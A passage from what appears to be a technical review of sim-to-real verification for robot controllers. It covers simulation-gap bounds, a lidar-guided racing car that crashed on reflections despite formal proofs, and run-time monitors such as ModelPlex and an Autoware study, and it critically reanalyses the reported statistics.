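Testing new starting states in the same simulator is a weaker substitute. It is useful for checking whether the gap function holds between the points used to fit it, but the simulator's friction, motors and omissions stay the same.

### Simulators with random noise

A controller that succeeds in one run can fail in another, even in Gazebo, the simulator that supplied the data. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) revisits a case from the 2024 paper in which a TurtleBot, a small two-wheeled research robot, had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The 2024 method assumed that the same command in the same state always has the same result, but Gazebo can add random noise to sensors and motors. The team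 ran the 2024 kind of controller, with its measured gap included, 1,000 times from the same starting point, and it collided in 44 runs.

In the new method, the team ran the simulator 1,000 times from each sampled state and command and averaged the next states. The stochastic gap function is an upper bound on the difference between that average and the equations' prediction. It includes an allowance for the error in estimating an average from a finite sample. This allowance comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that if the next state has variance at most M, the average of N runs differs from the true mean by more than δ with probability at most M/(δ²N). The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

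The accompanying guarantee gives a 95.95% probability that the robot's expected trajectory reaches the target and avoids the obstacles. This is much weaker than it sounds, because an expected trajectory is an average over runs. That average can stay well clear of an obstacle that the robot clips in 44 runs out of 1,000, so the guarantee would not rule out the collisions that prompted the work. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and command at a time, but the limit has to hold at every state the robot visits.

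The size of the gap is also a problem. The published limit is about 0.112 m per step on each axis, but the robot can drive only 0.01 m in a step, which lasts 0.01 seconds. (The paper's formula and constants give a limit of about 0.022 m instead, which is still about twice what the robot can drive.) No controller can guarantee that the robot will avoid an obstacle if errors can push it towards the obstacle faster than it can drive away. Either the synthesis used a smaller limit, or the controller's guarantee doesn't cover all errors within the published one.

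The simulation results are better evidence than the theorem. If 1,000 runs produce no collisions, the collision rate from that starting point is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The pendulum results are less informative. A controller built with the 2024 gap function let the pendulum's speed leave its permitted range in the noisy version of PyBullet. With the new gap function, the guarantee for the expected trajectory was 93.8%. The average of 1,000 runs stayed within the limits, but Sangeerth and colleagues do not show how many individual runs did.

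### Measuring the gap on physical robots

Developers can't place a physical robot in every state of a fine grid, but they can measure the gap between simulator and robot at randomly chosen states and calculate a limit on it that holds with a stated probability. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) did this in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, using a four-legged robot and the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely.

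Their world model for both machines was a unicycle, a point with a position and a heading that can move forwards or backwards and turn. For the quadruped, this model leaves out the legs. A separate walking controller, running 1,000 times a second, turned each command into leg movements. Every tenth of a second, the team compared the robot's position and heading with the unicycle's.

For each measurement, they sent the robot to a random point and, once it was within 0.1 m of it, gave it a random command. They recorded the difference between the robot's next state and the model's prediction, then continued the command for about another second to make the next measurement nearly independent of the last. The estimated gap is the largest difference recorded.

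The estimated gap is justified by the same argument as the cart's 300 successful stops. Suppose that more than a fraction ε of all possible measurements would exceed the estimate. The chance that none of N independent measurements exceeded it would then be less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. For the Robotarium, the team estimated a gap of 0.198 from 600 measurements. Since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.05, they could say with 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of new measurements would fall below that figure. They then checked it against a full set of 2,400 measurements, and it held. For the quadruped, they took only 100 measurements, so they could say with the same confidence only that at least 97% of new measurements would fall below the estimated gap.

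Next, the team added random errors to the unicycle model, no larger than the gap, and tested controllers in simulation. On the Robotarium, the robot had to reach one of three goals among ten fixed obstacles and three other moving robots. The quadruped had one goal and five obstacles. The team tried at least ten sets of controllers for each machine before finding ones that succeeded in at least 99% of scenarios, at 95% confidence.

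Trying several candidates weakens that confidence, as the 2015 paper on holdout reuse describes. If ten inadequate controllers each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Here the team simulated 20,000 scenarios with the chosen controllers as a further check, and the 99% figure held.

The controllers then ran on the hardware without further tuning. The Robotarium robots succeeded in all 40 randomized trials, and the quadruped in all 10. The quadruped result is encouraging given that its model leaves out the legs, but both sets of trials are small. At 95% confidence, 40 successes rule out only failure rates above about 7%, and 10 successes only those above about 26%. Akella and colleagues report no hardware trials of controllers designed without the measured gap, so the results cannot show how much including it helped.

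The guarantee is weaker than the trials might suggest. Its 99.5% probability applies to a single step. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding the gap, about 63% of 200-step runs would exceed it at least once, although that need not cause a crash. The probability also applies to states and commands drawn by the team's sampling routine, and those of a robot squeezing between obstacles may be quite different.

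The simulated errors are also random, not worst-case. The gap of 0.198 combines position errors in metres with heading errors in radians. If it were all position error, it would be 30 times the distance a Robotarium robot can drive in one step, so no controller could be safe against the worst errors of that size. Random errors partly cancel from one step to the next, but the errors from a motor that always pulls to the left add up, and the simulated tests hardly ever include such a run.

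Other ways of deriving a probable limit from random samples have similar strengths and weaknesses. Akella and colleagues used a form of scenario optimization, which looks for the best solution that fits all the sampled cases. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares scenario optimization with conformal prediction for estimating which states a system can reach. The two methods give identical estimates and parallel guarantees if scenario optimization is allowed to discard some samples. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) found that checking an estimate against held-out data can greatly reduce the number of samples needed for a tight result. The paper recommends this where samples are easy to collect, which is more often the case with a simulator than with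 a physical quadruped.

A measured gap also depends on where and when it is measured. In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), Akella, Ubellacker and Ames tested whether a quadruped could reach a commanded speed promptly and hold it. They scored each run, with positive scores for success, and searched for the command that made the simulated and physical scores differ most. The largest expected difference was 0.105 in the laboratory, 0.127 on a ramp of about four degrees, and between those values on grass and sand.

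The worst score in simulation was 0.014, a narrow pass. Subtracting the laboratory gap gives −0.091, so the physical robot might fail. It did fail in its worst laboratory test, walking forwards at full speed, with a score of −0.045. The team thinks the likely cause was the battery, which delivers less power as it runs down. If so, a gap measured just after charging would be smaller than the gap an hour later.

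### What a few measurements cannot establish

Sangeerth and Jagtap assume Lipschitz constants to get a limit for every state. Akella and colleagues avoid that assumption but accept a limit that sometimes fails. Huang, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) that a developer with only a few measurements has to make a concession like these.

A robot is about to carry out a fixed sequence of commands. Many learned robot controllers work this way, choosing a few actions at a time. The developer has a model and a few observed transitions, each recording a state, a command and the state that followed on the real system. A certifier uses these to compute a tube, which is a set of possible states for each moment of the plan. If no part of the tube touches an obstacle, the certifier declares the plan safe. It can also decline to answer.

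Ideally, the tube would contain the trajectory of every system that fits the observations, have a finite width, and require no assumptions about the model's error away from the observed points. No deterministic certifier can provide all three properties once the plan passes through a region without observations, a result Huang and colleagues call a trilemma.

The proof constructs two systems that fit the data equally well. It starts with any smooth system that fits the observations and changes it only in a small neighbourhood of the first state and command along the plan that have no observation nearby. In that neighbourhood, one version shifts the next state by a distance a in one direction, and the other shifts it by the same distance in the opposite direction.

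Both versions fit every observation, so the certifier receives the same input for both and must return the same tube. The two trajectories are identical until they reach the neighbourhood, and one step later they are 2a apart. A tube that contains both must extend at least a to either side of its centre. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no finite tube is wide enough for every a.

The theorem covers plans fixed in advance. A controller that reacts to its sensors could correct the error later, but it could not prevent the first jump, because its readings would be the same in both systems until then.

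Assuming the model's error is smooth and limited in size makes a finite tube possible. The tube still cannot be arbitrarily narrow, because a small bump in the error can lie undetected between observations, and later steps of the plan may magnify its effect. Huang and colleagues therefore propose ForeReach, a certifier that requires the developer to supply Lipschitz constants for the model's error. These constants have to come from outside the data, for example from known physics with limits on each parameter.

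The certifier checks the constants against the observations. If two measured errors differ by more than the constants and the measurement noise allow, something in the declaration is false. Passing this check doesn't prove the declaration true, because the constants may still be wrong in places that nobody has measured.

This is a problem for methods that estimate Lipschitz constants from samples, as Sangeerth and Jagtap do. In one example in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, the model of a car is exactly right until a turn requires more grip than the tyres have, so measurements from gentle driving would show no error. For a similar system whose error appears only above a certain speed, three methods of estimating the constant from slow runs all returned zero. Sangeerth and Jagtap sample their simulators densely over the whole range of states, so they would be much less likely to miss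 an error of this kind, but they could still miss a sharp change between two grid points.

The experiments compared ForeReach with global calibration, which finds one error limit that fits the observations and applies it everywhere. In the first test system, a simulated point mass, global calibration certified every plan that entered a region without observations. None of its tubes contained the true trajectory, and half of the plans were unsafe. ForeReach certified none of these plans. Along a corridor with plenty of observations, it certified 99.8% of the safe plans.

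More data can make a naive method such as global calibration worse. For the simulated car, its tube contained 42% of the trajectories outside the observed corridor with 25 observations, but only 4.5% with 400. The extra observations all came from inside the corridor, where the model was accurate, so they narrowed the tube but gave no information about the region outside. Where the measurements are taken matters more than how many there are. When Huang and colleagues took the 400 observations in the regions visited by a learned controller's plans instead, the share of safe plans that ForeReach certified rose from 69.5% to 97.1%.

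They also tested a false declaration, a Lipschitz bound about 32 times too small. It passed the check because the observations happened not to contradict it. Without measurement noise, ForeReach then certified a plan that ended in a collision. Even after they halved the bound again, the check rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

A scorer with a separate simulator can do better than this kind of passive check. After a developer declares a limit on the model's error, the scorer can start the simulator in states that the controller is likely to reach but the developer has no data on, and look for errors above that limit.

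## A verified racing car in a corridor with reflective walls

A world model also has to describe what the controller's sensors will report. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified neural networks that steered a small racing car using laser distance readings, then drove the car in a real corridor. The networks did well when the corridor's reflective surfaces were covered, but two of them crashed in 18 of their 20 runs when the surfaces were uncovered.

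### The car, the sensor and the proof

The car is one-tenth scale and runs at constant throttle, so the network only steers. The world model describes the car by its position (x, y), speed v and heading θ:

dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dv/dt = 1.633(2.4 − v)

dθ/dt = v tan(δ)/0.45

Here δ is the steering angle, at most 15 degrees either way, and 0.45 m is the distance between the axles. The speed settles at 2.4 m/s and the network outputs a new angle ten times a second, so the car travels 24 cm between commands. The car's tightest turn has a radius of about 1.7 m and the corridor is 1.5 m wide, which leaves little time to recover from a bad command near a corner. The equations leave out sideways slip, but the team saw no significant loss of accuracy as a result.

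The car's only sensor is a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. A full scan has 1,081 rays and a range of 5 m, but most of the networks used only 21 rays. In the world model, every ray stops at the first wall it meets. If the wall is d metres away and the ray leaves at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading is d/cos φ, or 5 m if the ray meets no wall within range.

Even this simple sensor is hard to verify. With a wall 0.75 m to the side, a ray at 80 degrees gives a reading of 4.32 m and a ray at 81 degrees gives 4.79 m, so one degree of uncertainty in the heading makes the reading uncertain by almost half a metre. Near a corner, a ray may hit any of several walls, and the verifier has to follow each case separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

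The model leaves out reflections. When a beam bounces off a shiny surface, the lidar reports open space in that direction, even if a wall is a metre away.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks in simulation by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every step without a crash and a penalty for sharp steering outside the turns. They used two training algorithms, DDPG and TD3. TD3 is a later variant of DDPG designed to train more stably. They trained three networks for each combination of algorithm and network size, with two sizes in all, which gave them 12 controllers with 21 rays.

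The team wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm band in the middle of the corridor would drive for seven seconds, including a right-angled turn, without coming within 0.3 m of a wall. They used Verisig, a program that computes a set containing every state the car could reach. If that set includes no unsafe state, the controller is safe in the world model.

Verisig has to pass sets of readings through the network as well as sets of states through the equations of motion. It uses a trick that *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* describes. Each neuron computes tanh(z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. The quantity y = tanh(sz) is 0 when s = 0 and equals the neuron's output when s = 1, and in between it obeys the differential equation

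dy/ds = z(1 − y²).

Verisig can therefore turn the network into differential equations and pass them, along with the car's equations, to an existing tool that encloses the reachable states in polynomials with error margins. The margins tend to grow from step to step, so the team divided the starting band into strips 0.5 cm wide and verified each one. If that failed, they tried strips of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm.

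For one of the smaller TD3 networks, verifying a strip took 79 minutes on average, or about 53 hours of processor time for all 40 strips. About a tenth of the verification time was spent on the networks and the rest on the car and its sensor. With 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of 100 strips for one network and failed on another, and with 61 rays it verified nothing.

Verisig verified seven of the 12 controllers with 21 rays. It ran out of time on four and crashed on the other one. None of these five failures shows that a controller is unsafe, because the computed set can include states that the car would never reach.

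### Twenty runs for each controller

Each controller drove ten seven-second runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. The team counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a weaker requirement than staying 0.3 m away from it. These are the totals from the 2019 preprint:

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
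| 5 TD3, verified | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 1 TD3, not verified | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 DDPG, verified | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 DDPG, not verified | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| All verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| All not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

In the covered runs, the verified controllers were safe 91% of the time and the unverified ones 90%. Ivanov and colleagues concluded from these runs that the verification result was strongly correlated with safe performance, but a difference this small does not show a correlation in the usual sense. The totals do show that, without reflections, the sensor model was accurate enough for networks trained on it to work most of the time, whether or not they had been verified.

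The proof rules out every collision in the world model, so each of the six crashes by verified controllers in the covered corridor is a counterexample to that model. The team attributed the crashes in that corridor to lidar faults that the covers had not eliminated.

With the surfaces uncovered, the verified controllers were safe in 67% of runs and the others in 58%. This apparent advantage comes from the training algorithm. TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60, and five of the seven verified controllers were TD3. Among the TD3 controllers, the verified and unverified ones did equally well. The two verified DDPG controllers were safe in 0 and 2 of their 10 runs, worse on average than the four unverified ones. Two controllers are too few to suggest that verification favors bad networks, but they do show that a valid proof may give no assurance of safety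 when the model omits a mechanism.

The conference version of *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) revises some of these results. It lists 10 of the 12 controllers as verified and two as timed out, and lowers one TD3 controller's score with the surfaces uncovered from 9 to 5. In this version, the verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 covered runs and 64 of 100 uncovered runs, and the unverified ones in 19 of 20 and 8 of 20. Because both unverified controllers are now DDPG, the apparently larger gap in the uncovered corridor is better judged among DDPG controllers alone. Of these, the verified ones were safe in 14 of 40 uncovered runs and the unverified ones in 8 of 20, so the proof still made no visible difference.

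The published version also reports a direct check of the sensor model. With the car parked at a known position, more than 90% of the rays that had not been reflected came within 5 cm of the model's prediction. This is a reasonable test of the geometry, but it left out the reflected rays, which caused most of the problems. A scorer comparing a sensor model with real data should also count the discarded readings.

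### Reproducing the crashes in simulation

After looking at scans from the crashes, Ivanov and colleagues built a perturbed simulator in which five randomly chosen rays went missing around the turn. They ran four of the controllers in it:

| Controller | Safe in perturbed simulation | Safe in real runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
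| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The controllers are in the same order in both columns, apart from the tie. This agreement is encouraging, though a random ordering of four controllers would agree this well one time in twelve. The team also chose the fault after seeing the crashes, so the simulation supports their explanation but is not evidence that they could have predicted the crashes.

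Ordinary sensor noise would probably have been a poor substitute. The team had trained the DDPG controllers with measurement noise, and this did not make them safe against reflections. The team also failed to train a network that could cope with missing rays, and attributed this to the large difference between a reflected reading and a correct one. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) later ran one of the DDPG controllers in simulation with several sensor faults. The car crashed less often with random noise of up to a metre on the rays than with three or five rays missing.

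A larger experiment tested whether the ranking of controllers under crude faults predicts their ranking under more realistic ones. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) trained six new controllers for the same car and simulated each one 50,000 times with each of three sensor models. The first was the original model with slight noise. The second dropped five random rays for the whole run. The third was a neural network trained on the lidar recordings from the real corridor to imitate the readings at each position.

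They scored each controller by how far the car strayed beyond the permitted distance from the wall in the worst tenth of its runs. With the original sensor model, all six controllers stayed within the limit by an average of 3 to 8 cm in those runs. The controllers exceeded the limit by 8 to 20 cm with missing rays, and by 10 to 18 cm with the learned model.

The ranking on the original model was almost useless, since the controllers ranked first and fifth of six swapped places on the learned model. The ranking with missing rays matched the one on the learned model except that two neighbours in the middle were swapped. Yet the missing-ray model was unrealistic. On the straight part of the corridor, it led to steering commands about as far from those for real scans as the original model did. A perturbation can apparently rank controllers well without closely imitating the fault, provided that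 it tests the right weakness. However, this evidence comes from only six controllers, none of which drove the physical car.

Cleaveland and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly a controller can do when the sensor model changes. The limit is the controller's score under one model plus a measure of how far apart the car's paths are under the two models. For the best controller, the limit on the worst-tenth figure was 1.63 m, while the simulated figure was 0.10 m. Because 1.63 m is wider than the corridor, the limit cannot help anyone decide whether the car is safe.

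### Difficulty of verification as a sign of fragility

Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the width of the strips Verisig needed indicates how sensitive a network's steering is to its readings. If a small change in the readings causes a large change in steering, the set of reachable states spreads quickly, and Verisig can succeed only with narrow strips. Simulated runs of two networks that were hard to verify did vary wildly with the starting position, and both networks crashed often in the uncovered corridor.

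The preprint's totals partly support this idea. Controllers verified with 0.5 cm strips were safe in 45 of 50 uncovered runs, while those that needed 0.2 cm strips were safe in only 2 of 20. But the controllers that Verisig could not verify at all, which should have been the most fragile, were safe in 29 of 50.

In the published version, the controllers verified with 0.5 cm strips again did best, with 52 safe runs out of 70. Those that needed 0.2 cm strips were safe in 12 of 30 runs and those with no proof in 8 of 20, which is 40% for both groups. However, the training algorithm predicted safety at least as well as the strip width did. All six TD3 controllers are in the 0.5 cm group. The only DDPG controller in that group was safe in 2 of 10 runs, while a DDPG controller that Verisig never verified was safe in 8 of 10.

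Strip width may also be an unreliable sign because it depends mostly on how a network responds to small changes in its readings, and a reflection can change a reading by several metres. A network could be smooth near its normal readings and still steer into a false gap. The width also depends on the verification run. One DDPG controller needed 0.2 cm strips in the preprint, but 0.5 cm strips were enough in the published version. The verifier already produces the widths, so a scorer could use them to choose which controllers to test hardest, but they cannot replace the tests.

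### Proofs that allow for sensor faults

Some later work extended the proof but kept its assumptions about reflections. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network for each of five kinds of track segment, such as a straight or a sharp left turn. They proved that the car gets through each segment safely and leaves it in a state from which it can safely start any other. The proof therefore covers tracks of any length made from those segments, but only in a simulation model.

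Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, put the reflections into the world model. From 115 recorded runs in the real corridor, they trained a classifier that predicts which rays will be reflected at each position of the car, and set those rays to the maximum range. They then simulated four of the original controllers with these reflections. The controllers had been safe in 80%, 90%, 90% and 0% of their real runs, and in the simulator they were safe in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29%. (The third of these real figures is the preprint's 9 out of 10, not the published 5.)

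The simulator separated the worst controller from the rest, but its predictions were too optimistic for all four. A larger classifier that labelled every recorded scan correctly did no better overall, and gave 74% for the second controller. The team had trained on all the recordings, so they had no separate real runs to check the model against.

Waite and colleagues then added another network to the second controller, which was trained with TD3, to turn scans with reflections back into clean ones. They used Verisig to prove that the combination gets round the turn safely despite the modelled reflections. The proof split the starting range into 8,236 pieces and took about 1,000 days of processor time. It clearly improves on a proof that assumes no reflections, but it covers only the reflections that the classifier learned from one corridor. That corridor is also no longer a held-out test,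 for the same reason that Gazebo stopped being one for the wheeled robot. The team left a physical test of the new controller for later.

Another approach avoids modelling the scans. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) used a controller that first estimates the car's distance and heading relative to a planned path, and set limits on the estimate's error. They divided the track into regions and recorded the largest error in each region during each simulated run. For each region they chose a limit that the error would exceed in only a small share of runs, with the shares adding up to 5%. The limits were looser near the corner, where the errors were largest. They then used Verisig to account for every error within the limits and showed, with 95% confidence, that the car stays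 at least 21 cm from the walls.

The limits held in 97.5% of 2,000 new simulated runs, but like the certificates for windy days, they apply only if future runs resemble the sampled ones. Geng and colleagues mention reflected rays as a reason to measure the sensor's errors rather than model the sensor, but they took their measurements in simulation. They would have to collect runs in the reflective corridor for the limits to cover it.

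*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a worst-case alternative for controllers that use cameras. A learned model generates the possible observations for each state from a set of random inputs, and the verifier bounds every observation those inputs could produce. The proof does not cover observations outside these bounds, such as a kind of glare that the learned model cannot generate, just as the drone's proof does not cover masses outside the declared range.

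A developer could instead try to detect failures as they develop. Lin and colleagues built a monitor that predicts collisions up to five time steps ahead, and tested it on the simulated car with missing lidar rays. Their monitor uses the car's true position and an exact map of the walls. A car that relies on a faulty lidar for both would not have that information, so we can learn little from the results about how well the monitor would work in the reflective corridor.

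Reflections are only one kind of lidar fault. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) describes tests with the opposite error, in which 12% of the rays in a forward cone falsely indicate an obstacle 10 cm away. The same tests delay scans by 200 milliseconds and replace some of them with the previous scan. A controller that learned to discount long readings might pass a test with reflections and still swerve into a wall to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogues faults in outward-looking sensors, including noisy light detectors and connectors loosened by vibration, and provides software for injecting faults. A scorer could use such a catalogue to test for faults that neither the developer nor the scorer has yet seen in a crash.

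## A driving controller with a verified model and run-time monitors

The racing car's designers added reflections to their world model only after the car had crashed. Another way to deal with unforeseen faults is to keep the world model simple and check at run time that the machine still behaves as the model assumes. Dalrymple's original plan for ARIA included such monitors. The machine is then guaranteed to be safe only as long as the monitors find no mismatch. After an alarm, safety depends on a fallback that still works, such as braking.

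### ModelPlex and the water tank

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) showed how to derive such checks from a safety proof. In its main example, a controller must keep a water tank from overflowing. The controller reads the level x at least once every ε seconds and sets the net inflow f. If the tank's capacity is m litres, f may be at most (m − x)/ε, the inflow that would exactly fill the tank in ε seconds.

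ModelPlex compares successive readings, because monitoring the safety condition itself would detect a violation only after the tank had overflowed. It checks that the chosen inflow was within its limit, that no more than ε seconds passed, and that the level changed by f times the elapsed time, within a tolerance for physical effects the model omits.

The monitor checks the inflow before the valves move, so it can replace a bad command with a safe one. It can check the water level only afterwards. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9.8, and readings come every half second. The highest permitted inflow is 0.4 litres per second. If the valve sticks and lets in 1 litre per second, half a litre can flow in before the monitor detects the fault, but the tank has room for only 0.2 litres. If the valve had stuck when the tank held 5 litres, the monitor would have detected the fault with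 4.5 litres of room left.

ModelPlex therefore adds a prediction monitor, which rejects any command that could cause an overflow if the real flow differed from the model by up to a stated amount. With an allowance of 0.1 litres per second, the flow limit when the tank holds 9.8 litres falls to 0.3 litres per second. That allowance would not have helped with the stuck valve, which caused a much larger error. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible if the system can deviate from the model without limit.

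Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, compiled such monitors into machine code, with proofs for each step, and ran them on a small wheeled robot. When a deliberately faulty controller sped up near an obstacle, the monitor stopped the robot in time. The proof covers this case because the fault was in the controller. If the physical assumptions fail, the software can only raise an alarm and brake as a best effort. Braking cannot prevent a collision with an obstacle that keeps driving at the robot, and in simulation such an obstacle set off the alarm. The paper's text says that braking kept the simulated robot safe, but the plot's caption describes these runs as collisions caused by the environment.

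### The Autoware controller

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applied the idea to Autoware, an open-source driving system used on real vehicles. Autoware's planner produces a series of waypoints, each with a position and a target speed, and its controller steers and accelerates the car towards them.

The controller's own code is too complicated to verify directly, so Ishii proved properties of an abstract model. The model describes a waypoint that is x metres ahead of the car and y metres to its left. At each step, which lasts at most 0.03 seconds, the controller picks an acceleration a and a curvature k, which is one divided by the turning radius. The car, at speed v, then follows

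dx/dt = v(ky − 1)

dy/dt = −vkx

dv/dt = a.

On a straight road k is zero, and the first equation just means that the waypoint gets closer at speed v.

The model allows any values of k and a that meet certain conditions, and does not describe how Autoware calculates them. The car's arc must pass within about ε metres of the waypoint, the acceleration must stay between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s², and the car must have enough distance left to bring its speed within ε_v of the target speed. The proofs cover any controller that meets these conditions at every step, however its code is written.

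Ishii proved two theorems with KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about systems that mix software and physics. The first is that if the conditions hold at the start and every choice meets them, the car stays in a narrow band around its arc and has an acceptable speed whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. The second is that from any such state, with the car moving and the waypoint ahead, some sequence of accelerations will bring the car to the waypoint at an acceptable speed. Autoware may not choose that sequence, so only experiments could show whether the car arrives when the conditions hold. Neither theorem is about avoiding collisions.

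Ishii set up 163 drives on a map of Shinjuku, in Tokyo, and ran each in two simulators. The first, here called Simple, moves the car by the same kind of equations as the model. The second, AWSIM, uses the physics engine of a video game. Ishii cut the recordings into overlapping windows, each of which follows the car until it reaches or passes one waypoint. These are the results for ε = 0.2 m and ε_v = 0.8 m/s:

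| Share of windows | Simple | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Conditions held, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Conditions held, waypoint missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Conditions broken, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Conditions broken, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The car never missed a waypoint while the conditions held, in either simulator, at any of the 42 settings of the two tolerances. As an alarm for missed waypoints, the conditions detected every miss that began from a valid start. They gave a false alarm in 1.3% of successful windows in Simple and 1.5% in AWSIM. But the guarantee did not apply to about 16% of all windows in Simple and 23% in AWSIM.

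The same tolerances suited both simulators, so a developer who had chosen them in Simple would not have had to change them for AWSIM. At ε = 0.05 m, the share of windows in which the conditions held and the car arrived fell to 64% in Simple and 44% in AWSIM. Ishii concluded that Autoware's real accuracy is about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they would be if the thousands of windows were independent, because many windows come from the same drive. AWSIM produced recordings for 144 drives. If we count each drive once, finding no failures rules out only a failure rate above about 2% of drives, at 95% confidence.

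The analysis also left out some failures. Seven drives in Simple and 19 in AWSIM produced no recording because planning or control failed, and Ishii removed windows that did not cover the whole path to the waypoint. If a simulation broke down while all the conditions held, the analysis would not have counted its last window. Drives tended to fail in turns with a radius under 5 m, for reasons that remain unclear. Leaving out these failures is reasonable for a study of the controller alone, but a scorer should count them. The scorer would also have to check that the failures are real, because the study's first version counted 41 failed drives in AWSIM that Ishii later attributed to a probable fault in running the experiments.

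The argument for applying the proofs to Autoware assumes that the car follows the model's equations between commands. Simple is built so that this is roughly true, but AWSIM is not. ModelPlex would compare the car's next position with the predicted one, but none of the monitored conditions does this. A car that slides off its arc will probably violate the first condition eventually, but the alarm may come late.

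Adding the missing check could produce many alarms. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer and colleagues, 2019), from which Ishii took the abstract model, included a physics check and tested it in AirSim, another detailed simulator. With the best controller, the check failed about 4% of the time on a slow track with tight turns and 66% of the time on a fast one. No safety violations occurred on either track. The model was wrong on the fast track, so the alarms there were correct, but a car that stopped for each one would have made little progress.

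Ishii ran the monitor on recordings, so no alarm slowed the car. The study also records whether a condition failed at any point in a window, but not when, so it doesn't show how much warning the monitor would give.

### Monitoring a model that predicts probabilities

A single reading can contradict the water tank's model, but not a model that gives probabilities. If a model predicts that 90% of a rover's messages will get through, one lost message doesn't show that the model is wrong. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) test such models by scoring their predictions over time.

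One of their scores is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each possible outcome's predicted probability and its actual result, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The rover's model gives each message a 90% chance of getting through, so it scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 when one gets through and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 when one is lost. Its average should settle near 0.18 if the model is right, but near 0.66 if only 60% of messages get through, which is worse than the 0.5 it would score by always predicting 50%.

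After every observation, the monitor gives an interval for the average expected score. With a probability chosen in advance, all the intervals are correct at once, so checking after every step does not add false alarms. A differential version compares the model with a reference model and reports when there is enough evidence that one of them predicts better.

Henzinger and colleagues tried this on eight standard benchmark systems. When they inverted a model's probabilities, so that likely events became unlikely, the monitor needed an average of 33 to 54 observations to rate the model worse than a reference that treated all possible next states as equally likely. With milder errors, even a comparison with the true probabilities took 71 to 105 observations on five systems and was undecided after 1,000 on the other three. At ten observations a second, the warehouse cart would travel 13 to 22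 m at full speed before the monitor detected even the inverted model.

The models in these tests were wrong from the start. A fault that appeared later would take longer to detect, because the monitor averages over the whole history. If the rover's link worked as predicted for 10,000 messages and then got worse, the next 100 messages would raise the average by only about 0.005.

The average also weights every prediction equally, although an error in some states may not affect the proof. A weighted version can emphasise certain errors, such as unexpected exits from a set of states that the proof treats as permanently safe. Users have to choose the weights, since the paper has no general method for deriving them from the safety specification. The monitor must also observe the system's full state, which the car in the reflective corridor could not do.

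### Alarms that come too late

The cart on the wet floor shows the main weakness of monitoring. Its brakes are too weak from the start, but no sensor reading reveals this until it brakes. If it is moving at full speed, it is by then too close to the wall to stop. A perfect monitor would raise the alarm almost at once, but the cart would still crash because it is already braking as hard as it can.

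A slow stop beforehand would have helped. From 1 m/s, the cart would have stopped 16 cm from the wall instead of 20 cm, and a monitor could have detected the difference while it was still harmless. The controller could then have started braking earlier on the next approach. Developers can have the machine test its brakes at low speed whenever conditions may have changed.

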